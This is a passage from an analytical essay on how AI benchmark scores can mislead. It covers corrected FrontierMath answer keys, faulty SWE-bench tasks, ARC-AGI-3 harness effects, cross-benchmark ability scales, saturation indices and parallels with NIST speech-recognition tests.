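Tier 4's curve also joins scores from two different sets of problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the June 2026 update corrected twelve problems and removed seven. That left 43, two of them public, so Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 of the other 41.

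Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old set, or 18 of 48. If all nineteen faulty problems were private and no correct solution to them earned a point, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 29 sound problems, or 62%. If it had solved the repaired problems at the same rate, the correction would account for about 25 of the 60 points between its score and Astra's, and better models would account for the rest.

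A more direct check is to run unchanged models on both versions, as NIST did when it ran Sphinx III on two years of broadcasts. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the corrected set raised all models' scores and left their rankings mostly unchanged. It also reports a score of 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June, so most of the rise came before Astra.

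The rules also changed during the series. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text a model could read and write while working on a problem tenfold, because models were increasingly reaching it, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Epoch reran only some of the recent models under the new limit. When GPT-5 Pro set an earlier record of 13%, the testers entered the problems into a web app by hand and let the model search the web, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro finished one problem ahead of the second-placed model.

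A harder test was ready before models had finished the old one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 unsolved problems selected from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Anyone who followed only the hardest test would have seen the best score fall sharply in a month, much as the move from read speech to telephone calls made recognisers look worse.

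### Faulty answer keys

Errors in the Switchboard transcripts made progress look slower as recognisers improved. The same thing can happen on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. The model gets the existing code and a description of a problem, and writes a change that must pass tests hidden from the model. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%.

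OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an older model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description didn't specify, such as a function with a particular name. In 26, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention.

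These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the best model's error rate on the other 418 tasks fell from 10.4% to 3.2% in those six months. That is a reduction of more than two thirds, while the measured error rate on the full benchmark fell by a quarter.

But models had probably seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning mentioned a later version of the software that had the required feature. In a separate check, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. If the best model also passed 31 of the 82 faulty tasks, its error rate on the sound ones was 10.6%. A score of 80.9% could therefore mean an error rate of either 3% or 11% on the sound tasks, and we can't tell from the flattening alone whether the models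 had stopped improving.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the best score on 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) in one review, and engineers found 249 (34.1%) in another.

If every broken task were impossible, no model could score above 73%. The best model did, so some of the faults must have made tasks easier to pass. Tests that checked too little let incomplete solutions pass, and this was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks in the first review and 9.4% in the second. Even if models could pass all of those tasks, the limit would be 75% to 77%. The best model scored higher than that too, so it must also have passed some tasks with unfair tests or misleading descriptions,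 by guessing well or by remembering the code.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also look like the limit of a method. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated how many problems the models of the time could solve with unlimited attempts. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. The 2026 review found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, so the answer key probably caused part of the apparent limit.

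An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Many such errors may therefore go unnoticed until models are good enough to cast doubt on the official answers.

### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. It measures whether the model finishes and how many actions it needs. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, gives results for two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

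| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. Its best error rate was 37.3% without the adapter and 0.1% with it. That difference is far bigger than the one the time limit made in the 1998 broadcast test, and large enough to determine whether the benchmark looks saturated.

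News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The technology site TNW explains in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and admits that its own coverage had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

The standard harness is better for comparing models, while the adapter is closer to what a customer could achieve. The adapter's best run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000 with the standard harness, so its higher score didn't come from spending more on computing. ARC Prize now plans to report both scores, as NIST did with its separate speed classes, but a single curve should use only one of them.

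### Joining benchmarks on a common scale

When one benchmark replaces another, systems that have taken both can link them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model an ability a, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope k. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how varied the tasks are. If they are all about equally hard, k is high and a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most. The equation can also be written as

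ln(score / (1 − score)) = k(a − d)

so this is the log-odds scale again, with separate numbers for the system and the test.

Here is an invented example with four systems:

| System | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | – |
| Q | 88% | 5% |
| R | 95% | 12% |
| S | – | 73% |

We can fix the scale by giving the old benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The log-odds of the old scores then give abilities of about 1 for P, 2 for Q and 3 for R. On the new benchmark, the log-odds are about −3 for Q and −2 for R. Q and R are one unit apart on both benchmarks, so the new slope is also 1 and the new difficulty is 5. S has log-odds of 1 on the new benchmark and therefore an ability of 6. P and S are thus five units apart in the model, although they were never tested on the same benchmark.

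This method is weak because linking systems often score near 0% on the new test or near 100% on the old one, where a small change in score can shift the estimates a lot. If Q had scored 2% instead of 5%, the new test's slope would be about 2, its difficulty 4 and S's ability only 4.5. On a test of fifty tasks, that is a difference of one or two answers.

Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and the fitted trend steepened in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is only moderate evidence of an acceleration, because the ratio of the two rates, 1.95, was just below their threshold of 2, and in simulations without any acceleration, the method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

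One number per model also hides differences between subjects. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* put Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, 166 to 164, on its general index, which uses this method. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

The method suits language models because the same model can be tested on mathematics, programming and other subjects without changes. Speech laboratories usually gave their recognisers a new vocabulary, language model and training recordings for each task. BBN, for example, entered both the flight and the newspaper tests but changed its system between them. NIST's results therefore seem to include too few cases of one system being run on several tests to put naval sentences, broadcasts and meetings on one scale.

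For telephone speech, enough systems have been run on more than one test to allow a rough comparison of the tests' difficulty. One 2017 IBM model had error rates of 7.2% on the Switchboard calls of 2000, 10.7% on the 2002 test and 10.1% on the 2004 test. If every test has a slope of 1, the differences between the model's log-odds of error on these tests measure the differences in difficulty. We can then use them to estimate how an earlier recogniser would have done on later calls.

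| Period | Earlier system's WER | Its estimated WER on the later calls | Lowest official WER on the later calls | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2002 | 19.3% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 11% |
| 2002 to 2004 | 23.9% | 22.7% | 15.2% | 33% |

The estimates suggest that telephone recognition improved a little even during the flat stretch. The 11% is probably too high, because years of tuning on the 2000 calls make the 2002 calls look harder by comparison. By the second estimate, easier recordings would explain very little of the 36% fall in the official rates from 2002 to 2004. Both estimates rely on one linking system, a neural network, and the calls that were difficult for it may not be the ones that were difficult for the older recognisers. Results from a single system also can't show whether the slopes were equal.

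### Saturation across sixty benchmarks

To see how common saturation is, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks. They compared the best score on each, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference. The index is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap and close to 0 when it could not. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7.

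This count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. The usual formula divides by the number of test items, n, but they divided by √n so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate, which makes the standard error much larger. In the telephone test of March 2000, for example, the five best systems had accuracies between 69.8% and 74.6% on about 43,000 words. The index is 0.30 with √n, which counts as moderate saturation, and practically zero with n. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index with n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, though their order changed little.

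The index also can't distinguish a solved benchmark from one where methods have stalled. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as leading scores that are both indistinguishable and near the benchmark's ceiling, but they use the best observed score as the ceiling. Five equally poor systems would therefore get a high index. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and call such cases stagnation.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, with a high index for 55% of those over five years old and 43% of those up to two years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more test items were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated, since more items reduce the standard error. Tests compiled by experts seemed less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The sample may understate saturation because tests that developers had already abandoned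 were less likely to qualify. Most of the benchmarks had to appear in at least five developers' reports, and all needed a reasonably current leaderboard.

### Public tests and unseen ones

Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. But they compared 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones, so they could easily have missed a real difference. Secrecy is also meant to ensure that a high score reflects ability rather than memory. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the organisers report record scores only on unpublished tasks, to reduce the risk of leaks and of tuning to the test.

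NIST used new recordings in most rounds and scored every laboratory's output itself. Many current results come from the developers of the models being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in OpenAI's own simulations, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. Epoch runs its own FrontierMath evaluations, and has suggested that OpenAI's results differed from its own because OpenAI used better supporting software, more computing or a different selection of problems.

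Some developers may have access to a benchmark's private problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. If access had helped, the model should have scored higher on the 28, but Epoch did not find the difference statistically significant, and the held-back problems may have been easier.

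NIST's use of new recordings kept systems from relying on memorised answers, but made results from different tests somewhat harder to compare. Testers today could get most of the protection and most of the comparability by writing new tasks every year and running several old, unchanged models on them. This is easiest with models that anyone can download, because companies may withdraw the others.
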